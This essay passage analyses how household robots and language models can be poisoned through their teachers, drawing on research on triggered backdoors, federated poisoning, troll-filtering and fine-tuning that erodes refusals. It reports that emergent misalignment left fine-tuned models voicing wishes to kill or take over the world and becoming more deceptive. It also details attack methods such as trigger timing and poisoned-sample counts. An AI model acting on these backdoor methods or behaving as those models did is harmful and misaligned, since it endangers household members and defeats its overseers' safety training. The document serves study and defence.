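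The timing of the trigger mattered even more than its appearance. Kalra and colleagues allowed themselves 100 uses of the red square in each drive. When they spread these at random, the average score fell only from 833 to 795, since accelerating on a straight road does little harm. They then saved the trigger for moments when the policy was almost certain of some other action, and the average collapsed to −4,732, though results varied widely between drives. They measured certainty by the entropy of the policy's choice:

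H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

The sum runs over the five possible actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of each. H is near zero when one action has nearly all the probability. At such a moment there is probably only one sensible thing to do, so anything else sends the car off the road. (The paper's conclusion calls these moments of high uncertainty, but its method picks the opposite.)

Kalra and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit the whole dataset but can't see inside the trained model. After training, the attacker must place the trigger in the camera image. For the well-timed version of the attack, they must also read the probabilities the policy gives to its actions.

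A hobbyist with an SO-101 has all of this, because the recordings, the policy and the camera are in his house, and his ten-year-old has it too if she can use the computer. She wouldn't need to calculate entropy, because anyone watching the arm can see when it is about to hand somebody something sharp. She would have to replace the digital square with a physical object such as a sticker, which Kalra's group suggests but did not test.

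The owner of a NEO has much less control, since a 1X employee makes the movements in Expert Mode. But the owner still decides what is in the room. Poisoning with correct actions requires only that the same object be in view whenever the robot does a certain thing, and an employee has no reason to object to a yellow bowl on the table. This gap in the protection a human expert seems to provide may be narrow, because one household supplies only a few of the many sessions the company would train on.

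An attacker who poisons recordings may also need to change how the robot is trained. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1 per cent of the data and got a simulated robot to carry out the attacker's chosen movements in 86.4 per cent of triggered attempts, while it still completed 95.2 per cent of its normal tasks. They did this by optimising the trigger and training the clean and poisoned behaviour separately before merging them. A hobbyist who runs his own training could do the same, but a customer who only supplies recordings could not.

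### Three ways out of the house

So far the damage stays with one robot. A poisoned lesson can reach other robots if its recordings, or a model trained on them, are shared outside the home.

A company that trains its model on home sessions has to collect them, select the usable ones, mix them with recordings from other homes, train a new version, test it and send it to customers. 1X says it uses home sessions to improve NEO, but the other steps are a general outline, not a description of 1X's process.

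A scissors lesson with no trigger could fail at several of these stages. An employee might notice the blades while selecting recordings, or a test that included scissors might reveal the new habit. A triggered lesson is more likely to get through, because testers are unlikely to use the right red cup. If it did, the update would carry it to robots in homes with no connection to the girl. Many kitchens contain a red cup, so that trigger would go off by accident and somebody would report it. If the trigger were an invented word, the lesson would stay inactive until someone who knew the word said it to the robot.

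No experiment seems to have tracked a lesson along this whole route, and people don't usually train openly available robot models this way. According to Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*, each site normally adapts its own copy of such a model and doesn't share the recordings it makes afterwards.

An owner can also publish his recordings as a public dataset. The LeRobot library gives hobbyists a common format for their episodes, and other people can download and combine them. A developer gathers many such collections and trains a base model, a general model that others will adapt. Another owner who downloads this model and fine-tunes it for his own robot arm may not know whose episodes it was trained on.

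*SmolVLA* (2025) describes a model trained on noisy demonstrations from contributors in places ranging from university laboratories to homes. The contributors had not even named their cameras consistently. Bühler and Schutera count 481 datasets in the LeRobot community collection, with 22,900 episodes in total. If an attacker had to poison 1 per cent of the episodes, as in their experiment, that would take about 230 episodes, or roughly what five contributors provide at the average of 48 episodes per dataset.

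Bühler and Schutera call this an open question. Their experiment added the poison in the last stage of training, on the same task they tested. A poisoned public episode would enter training much earlier, and its effect would have to last through the next owner's fine-tuning on another table, perhaps with different instructions. If it did, the next owner's ordinary tests would be no more likely to reveal it than the mother's were.

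**Federated learning.** Many households won't want to send footage of their kitchens to anyone. *FedVLA* (2025) gives this as a reason for federated learning, in which robots share changes to their models instead of recordings. Duan and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. A central server sends the current model to every site.
2. Each site trains its copy for a while on its own demonstrations.
3. Each site sends back what changed in the model, with the number of examples it used.
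4. The server averages the changes and starts again with the new model.

In the most common version, the average gives more weight to sites with more examples. If site k has n_k of the n examples in total, then

new model = Σ (n_k / n) × model from site k

Suppose ten homes with equal amounts of data take part, and let one number in the model represent how strongly the robot responds to a red cup. The girl's home trains that number up to 1. The other nine have no red cups in their recordings, so they return the number unchanged. After one round the average is only 0.1, because the other homes dilute the girl's teaching. But the next round starts from 0.1, and her home trains the number up to 1 again. After r rounds the average is 1 − 0.9^r, which is 0.65 after ten rounds and 0.90 after 22.

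With 1,000 homes, the same calculation gives less than 0.1 after 100 rounds, so having more homes does help. Homes that own red cups and teach safe hand-overs would bring the figure back down. A real model also doesn't store its response to a cup in one place, and honest training on other tasks would disturb that response. Duan and colleagues suggest that a jointly trained model coped better when objects had swapped places because averaging keeps what the sites have in common and cancels their differences. The same effect might weaken one household's trigger.

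The experiments included no dishonest site, so they didn't test the effect of one. They did show that honest robots already differ a good deal. With three real sites, all using SO-101 arms to stack coloured cubes, the federated model succeeded in 43.3 per cent of attempts, against 67.8 per cent for a model trained on all the recordings together. Calibration was probably one cause, since the typical wrist angles at two of the sites were about 100 degrees apart. A server that allows for such differences may fail to detect a wrist that someone has deliberately turned.

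*Federated Art Chase* (2026) includes dishonest participants, although its ten sites teach a program to recognise drawings. The attackers follow the procedure and change only their own training examples, which is all a household would have to do. *FedNIA* (2025) describes a defence that screens what the sites send in and assumes that most of them are honest. That assumption seems safe enough for home robots. However, the privacy that makes federated learning attractive also prevents anyone outside the house from watching the episodes with the scissors.

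### Whether honest users dilute a bad one

The comforting view is that one bad household can't do much among thousands of good ones. For open lessons this is largely true. If 1,000 homes each record 40 safe hand-overs and the girl adds her ten, a policy that copies the mixture passes scissors blades first about once in 4,000 times. (With one hand-over a day in each home, that would still be one incident every four days.)

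The argument depends on honest users also teaching the robot what to do in the situations the bad examples cover. If the bad examples contain a trigger, honest users provide no competing examples, because none of them has ever used the trigger. The effect may then depend on the number of bad examples, regardless of their share of the total.

The best evidence for this is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and gave the larger ones more text, as developers normally do. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Counting variations and repeats, they trained 72 models in all.

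A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably on models of any size, but 250 worked on all of them. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training text. If success depended on the share of poisoned text, the largest model should have been the hardest to poison.

Souly's group found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This experiment is closer to a household's situation, since an owner supplies examples late in training and the behaviour breaks a safety rule.

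Gibberish is simple to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more examples. They also found that a trigger gradually became less effective when they continued training on clean text, and they did not test whether it would still work after the safety training that a commercial chatbot gets following its first stage of training.

Their attackers could write the poisoned documents themselves. An ordinary chatbot user can't do that, but can ask questions and rate the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study led from MIT, tested how much one such user could change the model for everybody else. The user faces the same difficulty as the girl who said "good robot", because praise strengthens only what the program already does now and then. So the researchers wrote prompts that made the model produce a false statement some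 of the time, and rewarded it whenever it did.

They first tested a privileged attacker who could insert false answers directly into the training data. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose the false statement about an invented animal in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 per cent of open answers.

Without that access the results were weaker and much more uneven. In multiple-choice questions, the rate rose from 5 per cent to 51 or 65 per cent, depending on how the user worded the request. When the researchers asked what the animal was, the model went back to its original answer. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16 per cent of the time. The exception was insecure computer code, which the model wrote in 60 per cent of open-ended tasks with the usual 200 examples. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier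 to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new.

If that explanation is right, robots are vulnerable too. An arm that can already pass scissors either handles first or blades first is like the model that could already write insecure code. A user could order it to pass them blades first and then praise it, without demonstrating anything. No one seems to have tried this with a robot that shares its ratings with others.

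Hillel's group also tested dilution. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model picked a false piece of financial news 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without poison. The number of poisoned ratings again mattered more than their share. The researchers suspect that honest ratings on other subjects don't bear on the false claim. Clean episodes without a red cup don't help the mother for the same reason.

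Hillel and colleagues ran these tests in a simulation, using ratings they assembled themselves and models with about seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The tests did not change any public chatbot's answers. In most of them, the single user supplied a tenth of all the feedback, far more than one person could on a popular service. When the researchers switched to another common training method, the false claim about the animal appeared in only about 11 per cent of multiple-choice answers and 5 per cent of open ones. The paper calls this comparable to the main result, which overstates the similarity.

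Experiments on robots haven't yet settled whether the number or the share of bad examples matters. Bühler and Schutera added varying numbers of poisoned episodes to a fixed set of 320 clean ones, so the number and share rose together. Kalra's group likewise varied the poisoned share within one dataset. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that the share matters. They write that attacks on robot models usually need a large share of poisoned data, because at low shares the clean examples interfere with learning the attacker's movements. The share may matter more for complicated lessons, such as turning the scissors toward a hand, which requires the robot to find the hand first, than for simple ones like freezing in one pose.

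With little change, Bühler and Schutera's set-up could test whether a few poisoned episodes still work in a much larger dataset. A researcher could keep the three poisoned episodes and raise the number of clean ones from 320 to 3,200 and then to about 20,000. The LeRobot community collection alone is large enough to supply them. If three episodes still disabled the arm, a company with data from thousands of homes would be about as exposed to one prankster as a hobbyist with a single arm. If the trigger weakened, the next step would be to find how many more poisoned episodes would restore it, and whether one household could plausibly record them.

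## Telling a malicious teacher from a clumsy one

A robot arm should refuse to learn the blades-first hand-over whether the girl teaches it on purpose or her father teaches it by mistake. But the family should respond to them differently. The father needs help, and he will probably record twenty good episodes once someone points out where the blades end up. Telling his daughter the same thing might only show her which part of the lesson to hide, so she needs limits, such as an adult's approval for anything she teaches about sharp objects.

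Confusing malicious teachers with clumsy ones is harmful, and it would be easy to do. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 bad lessons are malicious, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of the malicious lessons but also 10 per cent of the clumsy ones. On average it would flag 4.5 malicious lessons and 9.5 clumsy ones, so about two in three flags would be false.

Most researchers who study unreliable teachers try to work out which lessons to trust, without considering the teacher's reasons. The clearest test comes from chatbots.

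### Helpers and trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a benchmark at Meta called SafetyMix. A program has to learn to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 examples from simulated users who supply about ten each. Paid workers wrote the messages, and the researchers then altered the labels to imitate different kinds of user. Helpers label everything correctly. The trolls come in six types:

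- Standard trolls send ordinary messages and reverse the correct label 80 per cent of the time.
- Master trolls do the same with messages that are hard to judge, such as an insult without a rude word in it.
- Lazy trolls give most of their messages a random label.
- Safe trolls mark everything safe.
- Unsafe trolls mark everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls supply only subtle unsafe messages and mark them all safe.

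The lazy troll is the closest to a clumsy teacher, because Ju and colleagues suggest that its wrong labels come from laziness or mistakes.

Their main filters start by splitting the examples into several parts, training a model on all but one part, and comparing its predictions for that part with the users' labels. They repeat this for each part. Per-example removal then deletes every example whose label differs from the prediction. Per-user removal deletes everything from a user whose labels differ from the predictions too often, including any correct labels. A third filter removes the worst users completely, then removes doubtful examples from everyone else.

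The fourth filter blends trust in one example with trust in its author:

score = α × trust in this example + (1 − α) × average trust in the author's other examples

Trust in an example is the probability that the model gives to the user's label. If the model gives a message an 80 per cent probability of being safe, the label "safe" gets a trust of 0.8 and the label "unsafe" gets 0.2. The number α sets how much weight goes to trust in the example and how much to trust in the user who provided it.

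With equal weights (α = 0.5), a lesson's own rating and the average rating of the teacher's other lessons each count for half of its score. If a lesson is rated 0.8 and the teacher's other lessons average 0.2, it scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the teacher's other lessons average 0.9, the same lesson scores 0.85. A filter that deletes everything below 0.6 would delete the lesson from the first teacher and keep it from the second.

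The table gives the error rates on clean test messages for three of the troll types. Half the users were trolls, except in the first column. Guessing would give an error of 50 per cent.

| Filter | No trolls | Standard trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
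| Both combined | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Blended score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Standard trolls raised the error from 4 to 31 per cent. Per-example removal alone brought it down to 19 per cent, and the combined filter, which also took into account who had supplied each example, brought it down to 12. Against lazy trolls, both filters reached 8 per cent. This may be because lazy trolls are right by luck fairly often, which makes a user's record less useful for identifying them.

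Even the best filter was often wrong about individual examples. Against standard trolls, only 54 per cent of the data that the combined filter deleted came from trolls. That is tolerable when a mistake loses one good example, but the filter's deletions would be a bad basis for accusing anyone of trolling.

Against gaslight trolls, every user-based filter did worse than no filter, with errors of 28 to 38 per cent compared with 21 per cent. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data contains no correctly labelled examples of such subtle messages, so the comparison model can't learn the right answer. Per-user removal had the highest error, even though in this test it deleted 63 per cent of the troll data and nothing else. Ju and colleagues don't explain why.

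The girl with the scissors is somewhat like the gaslight troll. Her lesson looks competent, she always marks it as right, and if nobody else has taught the arm about scissors, the arm has no good lesson to compare hers with.

### Rude users and dishonest ones

In August 2022 Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website, which also gave it real users to study. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that the company would retrain the model in large batches instead of updating it live, which left time to filter what people had taught it.

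Ju and colleagues paid workers to judge a sample of users' messages. The workers rated 31 per cent as poor and 42 per cent of those, or about 13 per cent of the sample, as rude or inappropriate. The blended score was better at finding the poor messages than a filter that looked at each message alone. This supports the main SafetyMix result, though the task was to spot bad messages rather than dishonest feedback.

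Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, examined some 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. They describe about 30 per cent of users as adversarial or toxic. This overstates the number of committed trolls, because a conversation counted as adversarial if an automatic filter flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, such as two out of 25.

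Many adversarial users still gave honest feedback. Paid workers rated as good 81 per cent of the chatbot replies that adversarial users had liked, compared with 77 per cent of the replies in the same conversations that had received no feedback. When adversarial users marked a reply as off topic or nonsensical, the workers agreed with them slightly more often than with ordinary users. Adversarial users were less reliable when they marked a reply as inappropriate.

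Someone who insults a chatbot may still teach it conscientiously. A robot that ignored everyone who had ever been rude to it would lose useful lessons and fail to detect a polite prankster.

Xu and colleagues then used the feedback to train a model that judges whether a reply is good. Removing users who often disagreed with the model raised its accuracy only from 80.7 to 82.0 per cent. Training it on about 23,000 labels from paid workers, a quarter as many as the user ratings, gave an accuracy of 88.8 per cent. A modest number of labels from trusted workers therefore helped more than filtering out suspect users. Meta used both kinds of label and some extra safety data to train a new chatbot, whose replies the workers rated good 94.4 per cent of the time, up from 85.3.

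The share of hostile users also depended on publicity. Adversarial conversation was much more common on the website after news coverage and social media posts than during a small advertising campaign before the launch. A kitchen robot should attract less of this behavior than a famous chatbot, unless someone starts filming it.

### What has changed since 2022

Newer methods can do more with a liar than delete the lies. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each teacher a trust value that may be positive, zero or negative. The teachers compare pairs of attempts by a robot and say which they prefer. If R is the reward that the program has learned for an attempt, the probability that teacher k prefers attempt A to attempt B is:

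P = 1 / (1 + exp(−trust of k × (R of A − R of B)))

Suppose a teacher is choosing between two options, A and B, and A's reward is higher by 2. The teacher should prefer A 88 per cent of the time if their trust value is 1, 50 per cent if it is 0, and 12 per cent if it is −1. The program learns the rewards and the trust values together. It treats a choice by a teacher with a trust value of −1 as evidence for the other option, so someone who always lies is as useful as someone who always tells the truth.

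The program starts with no estimate of the rewards and weighs all the teachers equally, so the larger group of teachers sets the initial direction. When reliable teachers were in the majority, it found the right direction in about 99 per cent of controlled synthetic tests. It also did better than three earlier methods on four simulated control tasks. The hostile teachers were simulated and consistently hostile. A single trust value does not accurately describe a prankster who lies only about one thing, such as scissors.

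Reinforcement learning from noisy feedback is studied more often than learning from malicious feedback, and *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports learning in three domains with up to 40 per cent noise. Subtle hostility remains harder to handle. *To trust or not to trust* (2025), which scores messages that AI programs send one another, reports that its method works best on obvious errors and irrelevant content, and that well-formed malicious messages are harder to detect.

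False alarms also remain a problem. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tested language models that learned jointly from five honest users and two malicious ones. Its new method reduced the malicious users' influence to about zero and kept all five honest users. An older method, FoolsGold, also suppressed the malicious users but shut out one honest user in most rounds.

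Disagreement with a model is also not proof of bad teaching because the model may miss a good correction. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that user feedback helped language models fix problems they otherwise missed. Other language models, used as judges, often rated the worse answer above the corrected one. A filter that deletes whatever a model disagrees with could therefore delete the most useful lessons.

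### A family of four and an owner who lives alone

These methods transfer poorly to a home because they need honest teachers to compare the dishonest one with. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, state the requirement openly: more than half the trainers must be better than chance. Their system asks several people whether an action was good and keeps a record of how often each agrees with the group's verdict. With no prior opinion about a trainer, trust works out as:

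trust = (agreements + 1) / (agreements + disagreements + 2)

(The full system gives less weight to close verdicts, and relies on a more cautious vote while it knows little about the trainers. The calculations here leave that out.)

Suppose all four members of the girl's family judge the same eight hand-overs. Her parents and brother praise the robot every time for offering the handle first, and she scolds it every time for the same thing. Her parents and brother each end with a trust of 9/10 = 0.9, and she ends with 1/10 = 0.1.

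The next day only the two children are in the kitchen. The brother praises a handles-first hand-over and his sister scolds it. The probability that he is right is (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or 98.8 per cent. Her scolding raises that probability because the system estimates that she gives wrong feedback 90 per cent of the time.

She can also get round this by lying only about scissors. If she agrees with her family on 95 other judgements and lies in five about scissors, her trust score is 96/102, or 94 per cent. The system will then accept what she says about scissors whenever nobody else is there to contradict her.

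She could also recruit her brother, which makes it two against two, or teach more than anyone else. The SafetyMix filters compare each lesson with a model trained on the other lessons, so a person who supplies most of the lessons largely decides what counts as normal. If her parents record 50 hand-overs between them and she records 60, the filters may treat her parents as the trolls.

Majority voting can also be unfair. A father who can use only one hand may need objects passed to him in a way that nobody else in the family wants, so his votes would look much like a prankster's.

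Guo and colleagues' formula compares each teacher's judgements with the majority's. An owner who lives alone is the whole group, so he always agrees with it, and his trust score rises toward 1 whatever he teaches.

The blended score is worse still, because it can rate a consistently hostile owner above a muddled but well-meaning one. Suppose a hostile owner always teaches blades first, and a model trained on his other lessons gives each one a probability of 0.95. His average is also 0.95, so every lesson scores 0.95. A clumsy owner gets it right seven times in ten, so the model gives his good lessons 0.7 and his bad ones 0.3, an average of 0.58. If the score weights each lesson's probability and the owner's average equally, his good lessons score about 0.64 and his bad ones 0.44. A cut-off of 0.7 would delete all the clumsy owner's lessons and keep all the hostile owner's.

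Negative trust cannot solve this either. As with corrections by hand, an honest owner who prefers blades first and a hostile one who knows that blades first is worse can give identical answers. Hosseini and colleagues describe this ambiguity and use the reliable majority to resolve it.

A manufacturer could compare an owner's lessons with those taught in other homes, which would provide the majority that a single home lacks. This might expose a man who is the only customer teaching his robot to block a doorway. But the comparison measures how unusual a lesson is, and many unusual lessons are harmless, so it would also flag the owner with one usable hand, much as FoolsGold shut out an honest user. It also requires the home to share information about what its owner teaches.

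### Robots with unreliable teachers

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, use the outcome of the task instead of a majority. Their robot receives a reward that is always correct but rare, such as points for a successful grasp, as well as frequent praise and blame that may be wrong. After each attempt, it compares the feedback with the total reward:

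trust in praise = (best total seen with this action − lowest total) / (highest total − lowest total)

Trust in blame is 1 minus trust in praise. If total scores have ranged from −10 to 90 and the best attempt that included a certain action scored 80, praise for that action gets a trust of 0.9 and blame gets 0.1. The robot keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and ignores the rest. It calculates trust separately for each action, so it could in principle trust the girl's feedback about spoons but not about scissors.

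In a simulated sorting task, the researchers tested six levels of wrong feedback, from none of the situations to all of them. They added their filter to three existing methods, including *Policy Shaping*, which was designed for infrequent and inconsistent feedback. Each method normally needs its designer to choose in advance how far to trust the teacher. The filter matched or beat most of these trust settings at all six levels for *Policy Shaping* and at five of six for the other two methods. When the feedback was perfect, the filter's protection against bad teachers made those two methods perform worse than they did with at least half of their ordinary settings.

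The test on a real robot gave weaker evidence. An arm learned to grasp a cup, and its unreliable teacher was a camera system that lost sight of the cup when the arm blocked its view, rather than a careless or hostile person. The filter gave the highest average score, but with five runs per method, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.44).

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues stress that a robot with an imperfect teacher cannot tell what behaviour people want without a correct reward or some other outside information. The reward must also measure the right thing. If it counted every delivery of the scissors as a success, the girl's praise would look trustworthy.

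In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022), 28 people advised a robot arm on sorting objects into boxes. In the first two experiments, the correct box depended on weight, but the researchers gave the objects and boxes matching colours. This misled many participants, who assumed that colour mattered and gave wrong advice in good faith.

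The robot looks for three warning signs: whether the advice for a situation keeps changing, whether it leads to poor results, and whether the person seems unsure. It calculates consistency from the last ten pieces of advice:

consistency = (share of advice recommending this action − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0 if that is negative

The score is 0.4 when seven of ten pieces of advice match, and 1 when all ten do. The robot then sets its trust in the advice to the lowest of the three signals. Using only consistency and results, it learned faster from the participants' recorded advice than a robot that just relied less on its teacher over time.

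Consistently wrong advice was harder to handle. In a simulated maze where the teacher always gave the same bad advice at one square, those two signals were no better than the simpler approach, and both learned more slowly than a program with no teacher. The third signal helped there, but only because the simulation assumed that people who give wrong advice usually look uncertain.

Real people hesitate when they are unsure. In the last experiment, participants took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object and 1.17 seconds for a familiar one. But in the first experiment, where many were confidently wrong about colour, they chose boxes slightly faster than they gave other advice. Hesitation is a sign of doubt, which a child who has planned her prank may not feel. Facial movements were even less useful because they did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice,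 and the researchers had to leave out seven participants whose beards interfered with the measurements.

Demonstrations need a different approach because they contain no separate score to check. One option is to weight them by quality. In the earlier example, the mother recorded 40 hand-overs and her daughter 10. If each of the girl's episodes counted only a tenth as much in training, a policy that copied the mixture would pass scissors blades first 2.4 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent. But somebody has to set the weights, and *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that scoring a dataset takes time because an expert must watch and grade the demonstrations. A grader who sees blades near a hand would also score the father's episodes as low as the girl's.

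The mother could also check the recordings before training. If she watches ten of the 50 episodes at random, she has a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one of her daughter's. That takes two and a half minutes at 15 seconds an episode. Finding one of three bad episodes among 323 is much harder. Watching ten at random gives her a 9 per cent chance, and she would need to watch about 67 for a 50 per cent chance. She must also recognise a bad episode when she sees one. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes robot recordings that look safe but still corrupt later training.

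### Signs of intent

None of these robot tests included a person who was trying to teach harmful behavior, so we can only infer what might distinguish such a person from a clumsy teacher.

Consistent errors show that a teacher has a method, but not whether the teacher knows that it is dangerous. If a teacher paid no attention to which way the scissors pointed, and each direction were equally likely, the chance of recording 20 blades-first hand-overs in a row would be about one in a million. Carelessness therefore does not explain the girl's 20 episodes. It does not explain her father's either, because his grip puts the blades first every time.

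To find out more, the robot might show the teacher a picture of the hand-over with the blades marked and ask, before saving the lesson, whether they should point at the person. The father would probably be alarmed and start again. His daughter would say yes, or record the same thing later in a less obvious way. A teacher who repeats a dangerous lesson after a clear warning can no longer claim not to have known about the danger. The warning would have to be clear to a child, though, and if a four-year-old presses "yes" to everything, her answer isn't evidence of malice.

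Other signs would suggest malice without proving it. The girl teaches spoons correctly and scissors wrongly, twists the arm's wrist back when it does the right thing, and perhaps teaches it only when her parents are out. Each of these has an innocent explanation. Together they would justify asking an adult to look at the recordings, which does far less harm than wrongly locking someone out.

### Knowing who is teaching

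All the methods that judge teachers by their record require a way to identify the teacher. Hosseini and colleagues' program receives a number that identifies the teacher of each comparison, and Scherf's participants used a tablet during their own sessions. None of these studies required the system to identify the person standing next to the robot.

Identifying who is teaching a robot is difficult at home. An arm that someone guides by hand senses the force but not whose hand it is. The robot could recognise faces or voices, or require each person to sign in, but a child can get around these checks by borrowing a parent's phone, playing a recording of the parent's voice, or waiting until the parent has signed in and left the room. Face recognition would also mean storing facial data from children and guests.

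Misidentifying a teacher is worse than not identifying one, because the robot may trust a prankster on the strength of someone else's record. If it mistakes a girl for her mother, it gives her the mother's higher score, then counts any lessons that turn out badly against the mother. A robot might reasonably treat an unidentified teacher as someone with no record, and ask for confirmation before it learns anything risky.

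Even if a robot could identify its teacher with certainty, that wouldn't establish what the lesson is for. Suppose an owner teaches a humanoid robot to step forward, seize a person's wrist and raise a knife in its other hand. He might want to rehearse a play with a rubber knife, give his self-defence students a tireless attacker to practise against, or frighten the woman he lives with. The joint positions and the owner's praise could be identical in all three cases.

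A stage, a padded floor or a partner who has agreed to take part can suggest that the teacher means no harm, but a hostile owner can lay down a mat and say it is for a class. Even if the robot does learn the movement for a class, the owner could later order it to use the same movement during an argument.

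## Protecting safety rules from the owner's teaching

A safety rule is a limit meant to hold whatever the user asks or teaches. A robot that can't tell a rehearsal from a threat could still follow a rule that covers both, such as never bringing a blade near another person. But the rule will last only if it is stored where lessons can't change it. If it exists only in a model's weights, each new lesson changes those weights and can weaken it.

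### Why trained refusals wear off

Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on an owner's examples does nothing to preserve those refusals.

Even harmless lessons can do damage, as a toy model with two numbers illustrates. Let the probability that a model obeys a request be:

P(obey) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − h × danger)))

Here b is the model's general willingness, h is its sensitivity to danger, and danger is 0 for a harmless request and 1 for a harmful one. With b at 2 and h at 6, the model obeys 88 per cent of harmless requests and 1.8 per cent of harmful ones. If an owner trains it only on examples of obeying harmless requests, danger is 0 in every example, so training raises b and leaves h unchanged. Once b reaches 5, the model obeys 99 per cent of harmless requests and 27 per cent of harmful ones. A real model doesn't store willingness and caution as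 two separate numbers, but such training can still make it more likely to obey harmful requests.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how much fine-tuning weakened the safety of two chatbots, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. They tested each with 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score how harmful the answers were. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised the share of its answers with the worst score from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3 to 50 per cent. The table gives the same measure for three other sets of training examples, all with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

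| Training examples | Before | After | After, with refusals mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" character | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% | 22.1% |

The ten examples of the obedient character taught the model a new name and the habit of agreeing to whatever the user wanted, but none contained anything harmful. A child who teaches a robot that it always does what she says is doing something similar, and may think of it as a game.

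Mixing refusals into the training data helped in every case but never restored safety to its original level. With Alpaca, 1,000 refusals worked no better than 250. The method also requires someone other than the prankster to control the training, which is possible at a company but not with a home-built robot arm.

Those chatbots are now old, and both worked in text, but the general finding has lasted. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) treats it as established that limited harmful fine-tuning can substantially weaken refusals. It also cites evidence that a model may still represent a request as harmful internally after it has stopped refusing. If so, asking the same model separately whether the request is harmful might recover that judgement.

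### Bad lessons that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to behave badly in one narrow task could make it behave badly in unrelated ones, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world when asked about unrelated subjects. A domestic equivalent would be a robot that learned one harmful trick with scissors and then became dangerous around kettles and staircases too.

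The effect is real but less common than the first reports suggested. Betley's group got misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions picked for their interesting results, and 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein trained copies of each model on insecure and on secure code, to separate the effect of bad content from that of fine-tuning in general, and then had them complete 240 sentences. One sentence was about what they would do to someone who had betrayed them, and one model's secure-code copy completed it with ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy completed it with tracking the person down with a gun.

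GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only 2 of 12 open models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. A small model on a kitchen arm might be safe from the effect, but it would be unwise to count on this, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models with 13 sets of training data and found no clear relationship with size. Deception rose fairly consistently across the models, and one behaviour could change a lot even when the overall rate was low.

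Repairing such a model may be harder than it looks. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one model on bad financial advice, then on good advice. About 40 good examples seemed to cure it. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists several other fixes that left the bad behaviour latent or made it appear only in response to particular triggers. A mother who corrects her robot with a few good lessons might see a similar apparent recovery and think the problem solved.

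All of these experiments on emergent misalignment used text. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) extends the concern about lost safety training to models that also process images, but a policy that only outputs arm movements can't answer the questions used to test text models. The nearest test would be to teach an arm to pass scissors blades first, then see how it handles knives, hot pans and a cup near the edge of a table. Passing a knife blade first would be ordinary generalisation from a similar object, while pushing the cup off the table would be much closer to what Betley's group found.

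### What harmless lessons do to a robot

The best test on vision-language-action models did not include harmful teaching. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired safe and dangerous tasks that need nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 demonstrations, all of them safe. Early in training the models completed few tasks of either kind, but as they got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones.

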